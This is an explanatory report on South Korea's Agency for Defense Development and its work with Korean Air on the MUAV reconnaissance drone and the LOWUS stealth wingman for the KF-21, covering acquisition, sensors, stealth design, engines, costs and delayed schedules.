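# South Korea's Agency for Defense Development: the medium-altitude reconnaissance drone and the stealth wingman for the KF-21 fighter

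## The agency, its partners and its earlier stealth drone research

The Agency for Defense Development (ADD) is the South Korean state body that researches and develops weapons. It has developed two unmanned aircraft with Korean Air, the airline, whose aerospace division in Busan designs and builds airframes. One is a propeller-driven reconnaissance drone, the MUAV (medium-altitude unmanned aerial vehicle), now in production for the air force. The other is a stealthy jet, LOWUS (Low Observable Wingman UAV System), a demonstrator for drones that would fly in teams with the KF-21, South Korea's new fighter. Most public information about either aircraft comes from ADD, the procurement office that funds the work or the companies, so it matters who made a claim and whether it was based on a flight or a measurement.

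President Park Chung-hee ordered the creation of the Agency for Defense Development (ADD) in 1970, under the motto "The cornerstone of self-reliant defense", according to Yang, in *[Yang Nak-gyu's Defence Club] What About the Korean-Style Stealth Unmanned Combat Aircraft?*. ADD lists aircraft and drones as one of ten research fields, alongside missiles, naval weapons, surveillance and space. At its fiftieth anniversary, it told reporters that South Korea had a shorter history in aviation than in ground weapons. Yang reported in *ADD, Establishment of Missile Research Institute for Hyunmoo-4 Development* that the government told parliament in April 2021 that ADD would concentrate on secret weapons and on speculative "future challenge" technology. LOWUS comes out of the "future challenge" work.

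### Who does what

The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) handles money and contracts. The government created it on 1 January 2006 to take over functions that, according to DAPA, eight institutions had previously shared, including the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the armed services. The Republic of Korea's *Defense Acquisition Program Act* (2006), in its January 2018 version, lets DAPA choose the institute that leads a state-funded development project and commission companies to do research or build prototypes, for which it must pay them.

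For both drones, ADD leads the research and supervises the design while Korean Air builds the airframe. This split is fairly well documented for the wingman. ADD did the basic design, then brought in Korean Air for the detailed design and the system that links the drones to a piloted aircraft, according to an August 2022 company announcement that Kadidal reported in *Korean Air to develop stealth UAV squadron*. Other firms supply sensors and engines. In July 2026 DAPA and ADD showed two drone engines that Hanwha Aerospace and other Korean companies had developed, a turbofan suited to combat drones and a turboprop suited to reconnaissance drones; 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *韩国国防采办计划管理局：韩国首次公开自主研发的无人机发动机* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian agency Sputnik, summarises the DAPA release. ADD is also working with DAPA on a radar for unmanned aircraft such as LOWUS, FlightGlobal reported. The air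 force operates the finished drones.

Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), in Sacheon, is easily confused with Korean Air but is a separate company. It makes the KF-21 and the FA-50 light attack aircraft, and it competes with Korean Air in developing wingman drones. In *South Korea secures key technologies to develop stealthy, tailless UAVs*, Giovanzanti credits KAI with a tailless combat drone concept called the KUS-FC. The design is very probably Korean Air's, because FlightGlobal photographed it among Korean Air's exhibits at a 2023 air show and "KUS" is the prefix Korean Air gives its own drones.

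ADD is an interested party in this arrangement. Under the 2018 text, its president sits on the committee that deliberates on how the country acquires each weapon, and DAPA must consider the agency's opinion when it studies whether to develop a system or buy one. ADD and the contractors may also carry out tests themselves under a plan set by the defence minister, who judges the results they report. This is not unusual for a state arms laboratory, but it means that an ADD announcement of a successful test is a report by the developer.

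### Two ways for a drone to come about

A South Korean weapons project normally begins when one of the armed services proposes what it needs. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decides, after the chiefs have deliberated, whether the proposal becomes an official requirement. DAPA examines cost, timing, quantities and the state of domestic technology only after that decision, and then chooses between development and purchase. The project also needs a place in the defence ministry's medium-term plan, which the president approves and DAPA uses to draw up its budget. If DAPA chooses development, the prototypes undergo developmental testing, which checks them against the required performance, and operational testing, which checks whether they suit military use.

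In its plan for 2021 to 2025, the ministry promised the MUAV to the air force by 2025, as Kim (2020) reported. By July 2026 the air force's 39th Reconnaissance Wing had released footage of the first aircraft in operation, according to the defence reporter 오 (2026), in *[오동룡의 밀리터리 인사이드] 공군, 국내 첫 전략급 MUAV 초도 운용*.

LOWUS belongs to the Future Challenge Defense Technology programme, which DAPA began as a pilot in 2018 and a law of March 2020 made permanent. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) defines the programme's subject as innovative technology for weapons whose requirements "are not determined or are not scheduled". ADD's call for proposals of 19 February 2026, 국방과학연구소's *미래도전국방기술 연구개발사업 '26년 산학연 주관 개별과제 제안서 공모* (2026), still uses the same definition in Korean. The white paper presents the programme as reversing the usual order, with research leading to weapons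 requirements instead of responding to them.

Reports differ on whose programme this is. Kadidal assigns it to ADD, while Rajkumar (2025), in *Korean Air unveils low observable wingman UAV system technology demonstrator*, assigns it to DAPA and dates LOWUS from 2021 to 2027. Both are right in a way, because ADD runs the programme from day to day and DAPA authorises it. A notice inviting ideas for new projects, 국방과학연구소's *‘25년도 미래도전국방기술 연구개발사업 수요조사* (2024), came from ADD but cites a DAPA team's approval of that year's plan.

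Even if a Future Challenge project meets all its goals, no one is obliged to buy the result. The project produces a technology demonstrator, an aircraft built to prove techniques in flight. Before a production aircraft could follow, a service would have to propose a requirement, the Joint Chiefs chairman would have to accept it, and DAPA would have to carry out its study and choose a method. DAPA could then order further development, possibly from another company, or buy abroad, although the law requires it to prefer domestic products where they are available. No one has yet set the requirements for a service version, so a successful flight by the demonstrator cannot count as meeting a military requirement.

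The air force told parliament in October 2026 that it intends to field wingman drones in the early 2030s, according to 오 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 공군 "2050년대 6세대 전투기 전력화… 2040년대 병사 절반 감축*. *공군 '로열 윙맨' 투트랙* (오, 2026) described a plan that came a month later to pair foreign drones with the air force's American-made fighters and domestic ones with the KF-21 and FA-50. The plan is encouraging for Korean Air, but "domestic" also includes KAI's designs.

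### The fighter and its proposed companions

A wingman drone, also called a "loyal wingman" or "collaborative combat aircraft", is an unmanned aircraft that flies missions with a piloted fighter. According to Asia Economy, it takes on work that is too dangerous for a pilot, and because its owners expect to lose some, it has to be cheaper than a fighter and easier to build in numbers. Manned-unmanned teaming is the wider practice of operating piloted and unmanned aircraft as one group, with a person in the piloted aircraft directing the drones. In the version Korean Air described in 2022, one piloted aircraft would link with three or four drones. The drones might enter defended airspace before the fighter to scout or fight.

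The fighter ADD and Korean Air have in mind is the KF-21 Boramae, as TWZ's *South Korea’s Loyal Wingman Air Combat Drone Unveiled* notes. KAI developed it from December 2015, with Indonesia as a partner country. Six prototypes flew about 1,600 sorties in 42 months, "without incident" by DAPA's account, and the last development flight took place on 12 January 2026, according to Kadidal, in *KF-21 development programme completes flight tests*. In May the aircraft obtained its ruling of fitness for combat, the final hurdle of development, as 최 (2026), in *한국형 전투기 KF-21 개발 완료⋯착수 10년 7개월만*, reported, and an airworthiness certificate followed on 15 June, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's KF-21 fighter jet passes gov't-led flight safety evaluation* (2026). The air force received its first production aircraft, a two-seater, on 22 September 2026. A squadron pilot flew it from the Sacheon plant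 to Yecheon Air Base, where it joins the 156th Fighter Squadron, as Satam (2026), in *First Production KF-21 Boramae Delivered to ROKAF*, recounts. The plan is for 120 aircraft. Block 1, the version now arriving, is mainly for air-to-air combat, and Block 2 will add precision strikes on surface targets, according to 김 (2026), in *10년 도전 끝낸 KF-21···9월 '대한민국 영공' 지킨다*. (Plans for LOWUS also speak of a Block 1 and a Block 2, which have nothing to do with the fighter's.)

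### Kaori-X

ADD's interest in stealth predates both drones. Engineers measure stealth by radar cross-section, which describes how strongly an aircraft reflects radar. They express it as the cross-sectional area of a perfectly reflecting sphere that would return an equally strong echo. An aircraft's cross-section varies with the viewing angle and the radar's frequency, so a single figure is always incomplete. Because an echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, the range at which a given radar can detect an aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of its cross-section. Halving that range requires cutting the cross-section to a sixteenth, and reducing the range to a tenth requires cutting the cross-section to a ten-thousandth.

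ADD has worked on stealth technology since 1999, according to its September 2020 column in Asia Economy, *Defense Strategy Technology by Agency for Defense Development*. It began with shaping, radar-absorbing materials and structures, composites that let only selected frequencies through, and materials that reduce an aircraft's infrared signature. In 2010 it started a project to apply such techniques to an aircraft, with Korean Air as systems integrator. The result was Kaori-X, a scaled-down demonstrator for a stealthy unmanned combat aircraft. *Kaori*, spelled *Gaori* in some reports, is Korean for stingray, and the aircraft has a similar outline, with a swept wing and no tail.

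The tailless design was a large part of the drone's purpose. Fins and tailplanes add surfaces that reflect radar, so leaving them off reduces the radar cross-section, as Aju Daily explains. But a fin also keeps an aircraft pointing straight. Without one, the flight computer has to hold the nose steady by moving the control surfaces on the wing, and the software for this is hard to get right. Perrett, in *South Korea Shows Combat Drone Demonstrator*, judged that the programme was probably mainly concerned with flight control.

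ADD says the demonstrator first flew in 2015. Korean Air gives a consistent account, reported by Giovanzanti (2021), in which a sub-scale tailless aircraft flew within the project's first five years and the company worked between 2013 and 2016 on lowering the radar cross-section with new composite materials. ADD dates the second phase from 2017 in its column and from 2016 in a later statement, probably because the two dates refer to different contracts.

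ADD made the work public on 3 August 2020, when it presented it at the Anheung test site during its anniversary celebrations. (Perrett saw a Kaori-X at Seoul ADEX, an air show held in odd-numbered years, so either he saw it at a later show or the August 2020 presentation was not the first showing.) Yang quotes the agency as saying that this was "not yet the system development stage", meaning the stage that prepares a weapon for mass production. The research covered the aircraft's shape, radar-absorbing structures and control without a tail. Yang also lists goals for a full-sized aircraft, which would be 14.8 metres long with a wingspan of 10.4 metres and fly for three hours at an altitude of 10 km and half the speed of sound. A flying wing is normally wider than it is long, so the length and wingspan may be swapped.

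On 7 September 2021 ADD announced that it had secured the core technologies for tailless stealth drones. Engineers measured radar cross-section on the ground, using a mock-up covered in absorbent material, and tested the flight-control software in the air, using a miniature. Giovanzanti's report of the statement gives no figure for the cross-section achieved. Because the two tests used different objects, the announcement supports the claim that ADD had both techniques but is much weaker evidence that it had flown a hard-to-detect aircraft of useful size.

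Research on the materials continued under a contract that a government research institute gave Korean Air on 16 September 2021. The contract, running to 2025, covered radar-absorbing structures and ways to control the electric currents that radar waves create in an aircraft's skin. These currents can radiate part of the signal back. Six institutes and universities joined the company in the work, according to Janes.

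On 26 September 2023, military vehicles carried five small tailless drones through Seoul in the Armed Forces Day parade. Kadidal's *South Korea showcases stealth UCAV* reported that Janes assessed them as updated Kaori-Xs. They had a reshaped fuselage and a jagged, chevron-shaped exhaust where the 2020 aircraft had a round one, and their retractable landing gear suggested that they could fly. The identification is reasonable but not certain. In January of that year, Asia Economy's *'Secret Reconnaissance over Pyongyang'... Military Begins Development of Small Stealth Drone* had described a planned offshoot, the Gaori-X 3, a reconnaissance aircraft about three metres long with radar-absorbing paint, and the parade aircraft may have been more closely related to that. TWZ's *Little Stealthy Flying Wing Drone Displayed By South Korea* suggested that the drones could be used for surveillance,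 and possibly for jamming or attack.

In its 2020 column, ADD acknowledged that Kaori-X left work undone. A combat drone would have to be bigger to hold sensors and weapons, a bigger drone would need a Korean engine of the right size, and the agency still had to research how such aircraft could cooperate with piloted ones. ADD also noted that stealth aircraft become heavy and expensive because they have to carry everything inside. The United States had responded by working on small, cheap stealth drones that divide the sensors and weapons among several airframes and fly with piloted fighters.

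South Korea took the same approach with LOWUS. Yang, in *Korean Air Develops Unmanned Formation Flight [Yang Nak-gyu's Defence Club]*, traces that aircraft back to the stealth work ADD and Korean Air did for the Stingray. The new airframe gave up Kaori-X's most distinctive feature, its tailless design. Asia Economy explains that the designers restored the tail because a wingman has to manoeuvre quickly and fly steadily beside a fighter. They slanted its two fins, which sends less of a radar's signal straight back to a receiver at the side than upright fins would.

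## The medium-altitude reconnaissance drone

The MUAV is a long-winged propeller aircraft, more conventional than the stealth drones. It can stay up for about a day and photograph targets in North Korea from a distance. It belongs to the "medium-altitude, long-endurance" class, whose best-known member is the American MQ-9 Reaper. Korean Air calls its MUAV the KUS-FS.

### The aircraft and its sensors

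The drone is 13 metres long and has a wingspan of 25 metres, according to company specifications that the defence news site C4ISRNET reported in January 2024. Korean Air gave the first production aircraft's wingspan as 26 metres, according to Asia Economy's *Korean Air Rolls Out Korea's First Strategic-Class Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Unit* (2026). A 1,200-horsepower turboprop, a gas turbine that turns a propeller, gives the drone a cruising speed of about 190 knots (350 km/h).

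Other performance figures are less certain. Korean Air's sales brochure, *MUAV High Performance Strategic MALE UAV*, has zeros in place of the speed, range, endurance and take-off weight. In *South Korean MND eyes KUS-FS UAV for RoKA Ground Operations Command*, Kim gave a ceiling of 13,000 metres and an endurance of more than 24 hours, but noted that the company would not discuss performance. C4ISRNET reported that a Korean Air engineer later claimed an endurance of more than 30 hours.

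The Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026), in *南韓自研 MUAV 無人機將戰備 高國產率瞄準東南亞中東市場*, citing the South Korean business site ChosunBiz, put the operating radius at 500 km. Radio range is a likely reason for that limit, because at an altitude of 12 km the curve of the Earth cuts off a direct link to a ground antenna at roughly 450 km. Fuel cannot be the reason, because the aircraft would cover 500 km in under an hour and a half and could then circle for some 21 hours before turning back.

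Hanwha developed the aircraft's daylight and infrared cameras, and LIG Nex1, which reports from 2026 also call LIG Defense & Aerospace, developed its synthetic aperture radar. The radar combines echoes of its pulses collected at many points along the flight path, so a small antenna gives as sharp a picture as a very long one would. It works through cloud, which blocks the cameras. It also has a mode for detecting moving vehicles, according to a 2019 air-show daily from the trade publisher GBP.

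Most reports say the drone can take detailed images from up to 100 km away. From an altitude of 11 km, the line of sight to a target at that distance meets the ground at only about six degrees, so a ridge 300 metres high would hide roughly 3 km of the land behind it. This is a serious limit in mountainous North Korea, although the crew can reduce it by looking from several directions. A Korean Air official told Kim that the MUAV had identified a particular seat in the Seoul Sports Complex from about 130 km, but Korean Air is the seller, and Kim's report does not specify the sensor or the weather.

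The production aircraft is for reconnaissance, but the prototype had four attachment points under its wings. The military plans to arm the MUAV with Cheongeom, a South Korean air-to-surface missile, according to Asia Economy's *"Korean Reaper" Unveiled* (2026). ADD and DAPA do not appear to have publicly given a date for this or explained how a crew would authorise a shot.

### From take-off to delivered imagery

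A typical system has two to four aircraft and a ground control station, GBP reported. The station can occupy a fixed site or a 40-foot container on a trailer, and the transportable version weighs 24.6 tonnes. The station has primary and secondary pilot consoles and a console for the sensor operator. That suggests a crew of two or three for each flight, but neither the air force nor Korean Air seems to have published the crew size.

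The crew plans the flight at the station, and the aircraft can take off automatically under the station's control. The pilot then sends commands over a data link, while the flight-control computers keep the aircraft stable. ADD and Korean Air have not made clear whether the pilot steers throughout or mostly approves a programmed route. Approving a programmed route is more likely, because drones of this class usually follow one.

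Three links connect the drone to the ground. Two of them, in the Ku and ultra-high-frequency bands, need a clear line of sight between the aircraft and the antenna. The third goes through a satellite, which lets the crew keep control when the aircraft is beyond the horizon or behind high ground. There is no public information on how the system chooses between links or what the aircraft would do if it lost all three, though many drones fly home or circle in that case.

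Once the drone is in position, the sensor operator uses the cameras and the radar. The aircraft transmits the image data during the flight, and the crew can analyse it at the ground station. The station connects to the air force's command system and a military intelligence network, so commanders elsewhere can receive the results before the aircraft lands. The drone can take off and land automatically.

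The automation described in public therefore concerns flying the aircraft. People plan the mission, operate the sensors and study the images. ADD and Korean Air do not appear to claim that software on the MUAV selects targets or interprets camera images. Defence Blog, reporting the end of development in 2022, called the MUAV a "remotely-piloted surveillance aircraft", which is a fair description. The air force's chief of staff, General Son Seok-rak, has called it a first step towards a force that combines piloted and unmanned aircraft. He was referring to the air force as a whole, since the MUAV's crew controls it from the ground, not from a fighter.

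### Fourteen years of development

The Joint Chiefs of Staff decided in March 2002 to develop a drone of this kind, according to Yang, in *[Yang Nak-gyu's Defense Club] Surveillance and Reconnaissance Force Development Delays Continue*. South Korea also wanted the Global Hawk, a larger, higher-flying American reconnaissance drone, but the US government repeatedly refused to approve the sale. ADD began developing the MUAV in 2008, with Korean Air as the main contractor.

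According to 吳, the government suspended the project in 2011 because it seemed to duplicate a planned purchase of Global Hawks, then approved a restart in 2013. This explains why Yang dates the development from 2013 and others from 2008. C4ISRNET places the first flight in 2012, which is a little odd because the project was suspended then. Perhaps Korean Air kept flying a prototype it had already built.

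ADD was then due to finish in October 2017. That year, the late arrival of friend-or-foe identification equipment and defects in the data link pushed the date back 14 months, to December 2018. Longer testing added nine months, to September 2019. A critical defect in the air data sensor then moved the target to June 2020. Yang, who reported these dates that year, doubted that the agency would meet the last one. Development ended in March 2022, almost four and a half years after the original date, when the aircraft was ruled fit for combat.

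The sensor fault was serious because the flight computer relies on the air data system to keep the aircraft flying safely. The system measures the aircraft's speed through the air, its altitude and the angles at which the air meets it. If the computer receives a false airspeed, it may lower the nose needlessly or let the aircraft slow until the wings stop producing enough lift. *Design and Integration of a Dual Redundancy Air Data System for Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Won, Yun and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers at ADD and Korean Air, describes one protection against this. It classes the loss or corruption of air data as catastrophic, and notes that a failure is more critical on a drone because no pilot is aboard to help judge the situation.

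Won and colleagues' design uses two independent probes and two independent flight-control computers. Comparing the probes' readings can reveal that one probe has failed, but does not by itself show which one. The paper does not name the aircraft. The MUAV is a likely candidate, given who wrote the paper and that they submitted it in June 2020, but this does not prove that the design fixed the MUAV's defect.

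Reports of a crash are harder to assess. 吳, again relaying ChosunBiz, lists ice on the wings at high altitude, surface fractures, the loss of a prototype and recommendations that five ADD researchers be disciplined. The report does not date the crash or say which problem caused it. In *Korea UAV programs*, a thread on an enthusiasts' forum, the user Test7 attributed the news of a crash to Kim Jin-pyo, a member of parliament's defence committee, who reportedly added that the other prototype was grounded and that the protection against icing was inadequate. Another user in the thread blamed the sensor fault on moisture from clouds. Ice or water in a probe would produce false readings, but a forum post is poor evidence that this happened here. The sensor defect and the delay it caused are well established, and the crash is probable, but it is not known whether the defect led to the crash.

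A Korean Air representative told C4ISRNET that testing should have finished in 2019 and that the extra years went into making sure the drone was reliable. This explanation is compatible with Yang's account but leaves out the defects.

The military had planned to use the MUAV over the nearer part of North Korea and the Global Hawk farther north, but the delay left the Global Hawks to cover everything. Yang reported that one Global Hawk would need 24 hours to photograph 1,000 targets across the whole area, while the two types together would need ten. The Global Hawks were also not always available, as the title of Asia Economy's *Global Hawk Operational Rate at 50% Last Year* indicates. The shortage complicated South Korea's effort to take over wartime command of its forces from the US-led alliance command, because the two countries had made adequate surveillance a condition of the transfer.

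### The order and its cost

The government approved production in August 2023 and signed a contract with Korean Air, LIG Nex1 and Hanwha Systems on 21 December. DAPA did not disclose how many aircraft it had bought. Kilho Lee, who leads business development for Korean Air's drones, told FlightGlobal in October 2025 that the contract covered 12 and that eight more were under discussion. *Korean Air rolls out first production Medium Altitude UAV* (Rajkumar, 2026) refers to at least ten "systems". This must mean individual aircraft, since ten systems of two to four aircraft each would total 20 to 40.

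The contract is worth 471.7 billion won, or about 354 million US dollars at the time, according to C4ISRNET. Kadidal's *South Korea starts production of MUAV* gives 471.1 billion won as the total project cost. The contract works out to about 39 billion won (29 million dollars) for each of the 12 aircraft, but the price of an airframe is lower if the contract also covers ground stations and support.

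Estimates of the development cost differ more widely. Kim reported 488.4 billion won in 2020, while Yang gave 760 billion for the project begun in 2013. It is unclear whether the larger sum included some production. 吳 reported that DAPA has budgeted 51.1 billion won for the MUAV in 2027 and plans to spend more than 58.8 billion a year from 2028.

Korean Air hopes for a much larger market. Lee thought South Korea could eventually buy up to 100 MUAVs, some for the navy. Kim reported that the defence ministry was planning in March 2020 to buy about ten for the army. The known contract, however, is for the air force. DAPA has also suggested versions for the coast guard and the forest service, but an industry source told C4ISRNET that such agencies could not afford them.

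DAPA says that 90% of the MUAV is domestic. Kadidal notes in *South Korea rolls out first production MUAV* that the agency gave no specifics, so the figure could refer to the number of parts, their value or something else. The engine is the most doubtful item. C4ISRNET says Hanwha Aerospace made it, but Hanwha may not have designed it, and a forum user identified it as a PT6A, a Canadian design. Janes reported that ADD has since hired Hanwha to develop a 1,400-horsepower replacement by 2028. The 90% figure may be correct by DAPA's method of counting, but it does not show that South Korea could build the aircraft without foreign technology.

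### Entry into service

When development ended in 2022, the press expected the first delivery in late 2023 or early 2024. The ministry's plan for 2021 to 2025 had allowed until 2025. The aircraft missed both dates, the first because production began too late. In October 2025 Lee told FlightGlobal that the first production aircraft would appear that November, ground and integration tests would finish by the second quarter of 2026, and the MUAV would enter service by that September. Five air force pilots were already in training.

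The aircraft appeared five months later than that, on 8 April 2026, at Korean Air's technical centre in Busan. Kadidal's report of the ceremony gives 8 March, which must be a mistake. Korean Air's own announcement gives April, and Defaiya's *South Korea Unveils Medium-Altitude UAV Equipped with Advanced Surveillance Capabilities* (2026), which relayed the Yonhap news agency on 10 April, puts the event on a Wednesday, which fits 8 April but not 8 March, a Sunday.

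Korean Air did not hand the aircraft over for service at the event, which it called a "delivery ceremony". The company had finished assembling and painting it in February and had begun flight tests in March. Under its schedule, the air force unit that would operate the drone was to carry out integrated system tests and flight tests in July. Delivery and the first real surveillance missions were to follow in early 2027. DAPA also said that acceptance trials would take place in 2026 and deliveries would be made in stages from 2027. The start of service had thus slipped by at least three months since October, and probably more.

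In July 2026, the 39th Reconnaissance Wing released its video of the first aircraft in "initial operation". 오 reported this as the air force formally starting to operate strategic drones, under a headline about round-the-clock surveillance of the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea. The footage very probably showed acceptance trials. It appeared in the month Korean Air had scheduled for the tests, half a year before the planned delivery, and "initial operation" could equally describe a test flight by the wing or a mission. In mid-October, 吳 still described the MUAV as preparing for deployment, with more than ten due to reach the air force by 2028.

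## The stealth wingman: aircraft, engine and schedule

LOWUS is at a much earlier stage than the MUAV. Janes reported that ADD started the project in November 2021 and selected Korean Air on 12 August 2022. At that point the company was only the "preferred bidder", according to FlightGlobal, and had shown only a picture of its concept, provisionally named KUS-LW (Korean Unmanned System-Loyal Wingman).

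In October 2023 Korean Air exhibited a model of the planned KUS-LW at the Seoul air show. The model appeared to have weapons bays on both sides of the fuselage. Four months later, Defense News' *South Korea eyes mixed fleet of manned unmanned warplanes* (2024) still described the drone as under development.

ADD and Korean Air unveiled the first real prototype on 25 February 2025 at the company's technical centre in Busan. About 300 people from the armed forces, government, industry and universities attended, according to Aviacionline's Spanish-language report *LOWUS*. By October that year the aircraft was at ADD for ground tests.

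A Korean Air representative said that month that the company had built two prototypes (Kadidal, 2025, *KAL-ASD reveals new CCA amid plans to flight-test LOWUS loyal wingman*), but Kim (2025), in *Korean Air Prepares To Fly South Korea's First CCA*, called the aircraft on display at the October 2025 air show the third prototype. Two is more likely, because Korean Air said in December that it had finished assembling the second and was still working on it (Asia Economy, *Korean Air Begins Research on Open UAV Platform for Multi-Mission Operations*). Kim's count may include an airframe built only for display or ground tests.

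### How the airframe reduces reflections

ADD and Korean Air have said little about the aircraft's stealth features, but most are visible in photographs and the physics is well known. An aircraft's skin reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light. A surface that directly faces the radar sends the signal straight back, but if the surface is tilted by 30 degrees, the main reflection leaves at 60 degrees to the incoming beam and the radar receives very little of it.

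The fuselage, which TWZ calls trapezoidal, has sloping sides that reflect less energy than vertical ones would back to a radar off to one side at about the same height. The sharply swept wings weaken the echo that reaches a radar ahead. A straight edge reflects most strongly at right angles to itself, and sweeping the wing back points that reflection away from the nose.

The slanted tail surfaces also avoid forming a right-angled corner, which would reflect radar signals back towards their source from many directions, like a bicycle reflector. An upright fin and a level tailplane form such a corner where they meet. LOWUS instead has two surfaces in a V that serve as both fin and tailplane.

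The engine's air intake is on top of the fuselage, which hides it from radars on the ground but not from a fighter or radar aircraft flying higher. An intake is one of the worst reflectors on a jet because radar waves travel down the duct, strike the spinning blades at the front of the engine and come back out. However, the fuselage also disturbs the air reaching a top intake when the nose points steeply upwards. This limits how hard the aircraft can turn, although its designers restored the tail partly for agility.

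Yang reported that the builders had applied radar-absorbing materials to the surface, to reduce some of the reflections that the aircraft's shape cannot. Such materials turn part of the radar's energy into heat. In some, the reflections from the front and back faces also cancel out, which works best when the layer is about a quarter of a wavelength thick. The radars that guide missiles often have a wavelength of about 3 cm, so a layer of several millimetres is enough. Some long-range warning radars have wavelengths of around 2 metres and would require a layer half a metre thick, which an aircraft cannot carry. LOWUS is therefore probably harder for missile-guidance radars to track than for long-range warning radars to detect.

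The prototype also has features that work against stealth. FlightGlobal noted a long air-data probe on the nose, which is normal on a test aircraft but unnecessary on a service version. TWZ pointed out a camera turret below the nose. A rounded turret scatters radar in many directions unless its builders shape and coat it carefully.

ADD and Korean Air do not appear to have published a measured radar cross-section for LOWUS. The company representative told Kadidal that one prototype would begin flights to measure it around April 2026. Those flights would be much better evidence than ADD's earlier ground measurements, which used a mock-up of a different, tailless design. A flying aircraft has a running engine, moving control surfaces and gaps around its hatches, which can all add to its radar echo.

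### Size, payload and radar

LOWUS is 10.4 metres long and 2.8 metres high, with a wingspan of 9.4 metres. Its maximum take-off weight is 5,700 kg, according to the representative. TWZ compared its appearance to that of the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an American wingman drone, but LOWUS is about twice as heavy.

*Korean Air Shows-Off “Loyal Wingman” Concepts* (GBP Daily News, 2025) gives the same dimensions but lists the top speed, cruising speed and endurance as "not disclosed". The engine produces 5,500 pounds of thrust, about 44% of the aircraft's maximum weight, well below the ratio for a modern fighter with its afterburners lit. As a rough estimate from these figures, LOWUS could probably cruise with a KF-21 but could not follow it in a steep climb or at supersonic speed.

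The payload is 400 to 500 kg, or 7 to 9% of the maximum weight, although the representative said it could increase. That is enough for two 500-pound bombs and little else. ADD says the aircraft will be able to carry out reconnaissance, electronic warfare and attack missions, but fitting the equipment for all three on one flight would be hard.

Korean Air is working on a way to switch between these roles. On 16 December 2025 it signed a 19.3 billion won contract with ADD to develop standard mountings and connections for sensors and other equipment, so that crews can swap the equipment quickly. LIG Nex1 and two smaller companies are partners in the project, which runs until May 2029, Asia Economy reported.

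ADD is developing an active electronically scanned array radar for the drone, according to Kadidal (2025), in *South Korea unveils ‘loyal wingman’ tech demonstrator*. This type of radar has an antenna made of many small transmitting and receiving modules. It can point its beam in a new direction almost instantly, without moving the antenna, by adjusting the timing of the signal at each module. ADD does not seem to have said whether either prototype carries one.

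According to TWZ, a drone with radar could fly ahead of the KF-21, find targets and pass on their positions, while the fighter kept its own radar off and stayed farther back. Radar transmissions reveal roughly where an aircraft is, so this would shift some of the danger from the pilot to the drone. Distance matters especially for the first version of the KF-21, which carries its weapons outside the fuselage, where they add to its radar echo.

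### The Ukrainian engine and its Korean replacement

Both prototypes have Ukrainian engines. FlightGlobal calls the engine a turbojet, but Korean Air's table lists a turbofan, which is more plausible. In a turbofan, some of the air flows around the hot core instead of through it. This saves fuel and cools the exhaust, which makes the aircraft harder to find with infrared sensors. Ukraine's AI-222 turbofan has almost exactly the right thrust, but neither ADD nor Korean Air appears to have named the engine model.

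The foreign engine let Korean Air build the prototypes before a Korean one was ready, but using it in production is risky. A country that uses a foreign engine needs the supplier country's approval to modify it or to export an aircraft fitted with it (최, 2026, *한화에어로-국과연, '장수명 무인기 엔진' 국산화*). The United States can block exports of the KF-21 and FA-50 because they use American engines. The war could also interrupt supply from Ukraine, whose main jet-engine works are in Zaporizhzhia, a city that Russia has attacked repeatedly since 2022.

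According to Kadidal's *South Korea unveils new UAV engines*, DAPA says that foreign export controls prompted it to develop engines at home. DAPA cites two sets of American regulations and the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles, large drones and their technology. Because of the American rules, South Korea could not rely on an American engine, but the rules would affect a Ukrainian engine only if it contained American parts or technology.

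A domestic engine would not remove every obstacle to exports, because South Korea belongs to the missile regime too. The regime's strictest category covers drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. LOWUS's payload is right at that limit, and a larger version could easily exceed it.

ADD and DAPA began developing a turbofan with 5,500 pounds of thrust in 2019, two years before LOWUS. On 7 July 2026, ADD and Hanwha Aerospace held a ceremony at Hanwha's plant in Changwon to mark the start of the engine's ground tests. Kadidal reported that the engine was about to enter testing, while 최 wrote that it was already running.

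South Korean companies already make missile engines, but those need to work only once, for a short time. The new turbofan is supposed to last thousands of hours. Its turbine blades have to spin in extremely hot gas without stretching or cracking, and hotter gas generally makes an engine more efficient. The developers used Korean precision casting for the blades and added a thermal barrier coating, a thin layer that keeps some of the heat out of the metal. Kim (2026), in *The Final Piece of the K-Defense Puzzle*, reported that this was the first use of either technique in a South Korean long-life engine.

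A drone its owners expect to lose may not need an engine that lasts so long, but DAPA also wants the experience for a larger project, a domestic engine that it plans to finish by 2041 for the country's next piloted fighter. As an intermediate step, Hanwha is preparing a scaled-up 10,000-pound version of the turbofan for future stealth drones.

Kim Jong-ho, who leads Hanwha's advanced engine team, said that flight tests of the 5,500-pound engine on the aircraft were planned for the early 2030s, and that the drone could not really succeed if the engine failed. Hanwha has an obvious interest in saying so, and the Ukrainian engine is at least a temporary alternative. Still, his timetable is a problem for Korean Air, which hopes to have a service version of LOWUS ready in 2032. Even if flight tests began in 2030, that would leave only about two years to finish them and start production. The first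 service aircraft may therefore need a foreign engine.

At the same ceremony, Hanwha showed the turboprop meant to replace the MUAV's current engine, a project that began in 2021. Kim Jong-ho confirmed that the MUAV now uses a PT6 from Pratt & Whitney Canada. He said the PT6 falls slightly short of the required power and would probably restrict exports. Hanwha still has to make the new turboprop lighter and fit for flight, and expects it to be ready for use in the early 2030s. The MUAVs on order will therefore almost certainly enter service with the Canadian engine.

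### The promised first flight

Korean Air first gave a date for flying LOWUS at a seminar in parliament in February 2023. Kim Kyung-nam, a vice president at its aircraft research institute, said the aircraft would fly around 2025, according to Yang's *The Stealth Drone Scheduled to Launch in 2 Years*. The date later moved to 2026.

| Date given | Given by | Promised first flight | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
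| February 2023 | Korean Air | Around 2025 | Yang |
| February 2025 | ADD and DAPA | By the end of 2025 | FlightGlobal, Rajkumar |
| October 2025 | No speaker named | December 2025 | Kim |
| October 2025 | Kilho Lee, Korean Air | 2026 | FlightGlobal |
| December 2025 | Korean Air | First half of 2026 | Asia Economy |

The two dates given in October 2025 come from the same air show. Lee was already talking about 2026, while Kim reported a flight scheduled for December. By 16 December the company had publicly postponed the flight to 2026.

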